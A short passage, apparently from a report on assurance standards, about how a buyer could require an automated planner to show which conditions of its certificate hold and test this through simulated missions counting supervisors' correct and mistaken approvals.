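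The standard leaves the choice of level to whoever specifies or assesses the system. A buyer could therefore ask for level 4 and add its own requirement that the planner show which conditions of its certificate currently hold. To test whether this helped, the buyer would need to run simulated missions inside and outside those conditions and count how many bad plans supervisors approved and how many good ones they rejected.
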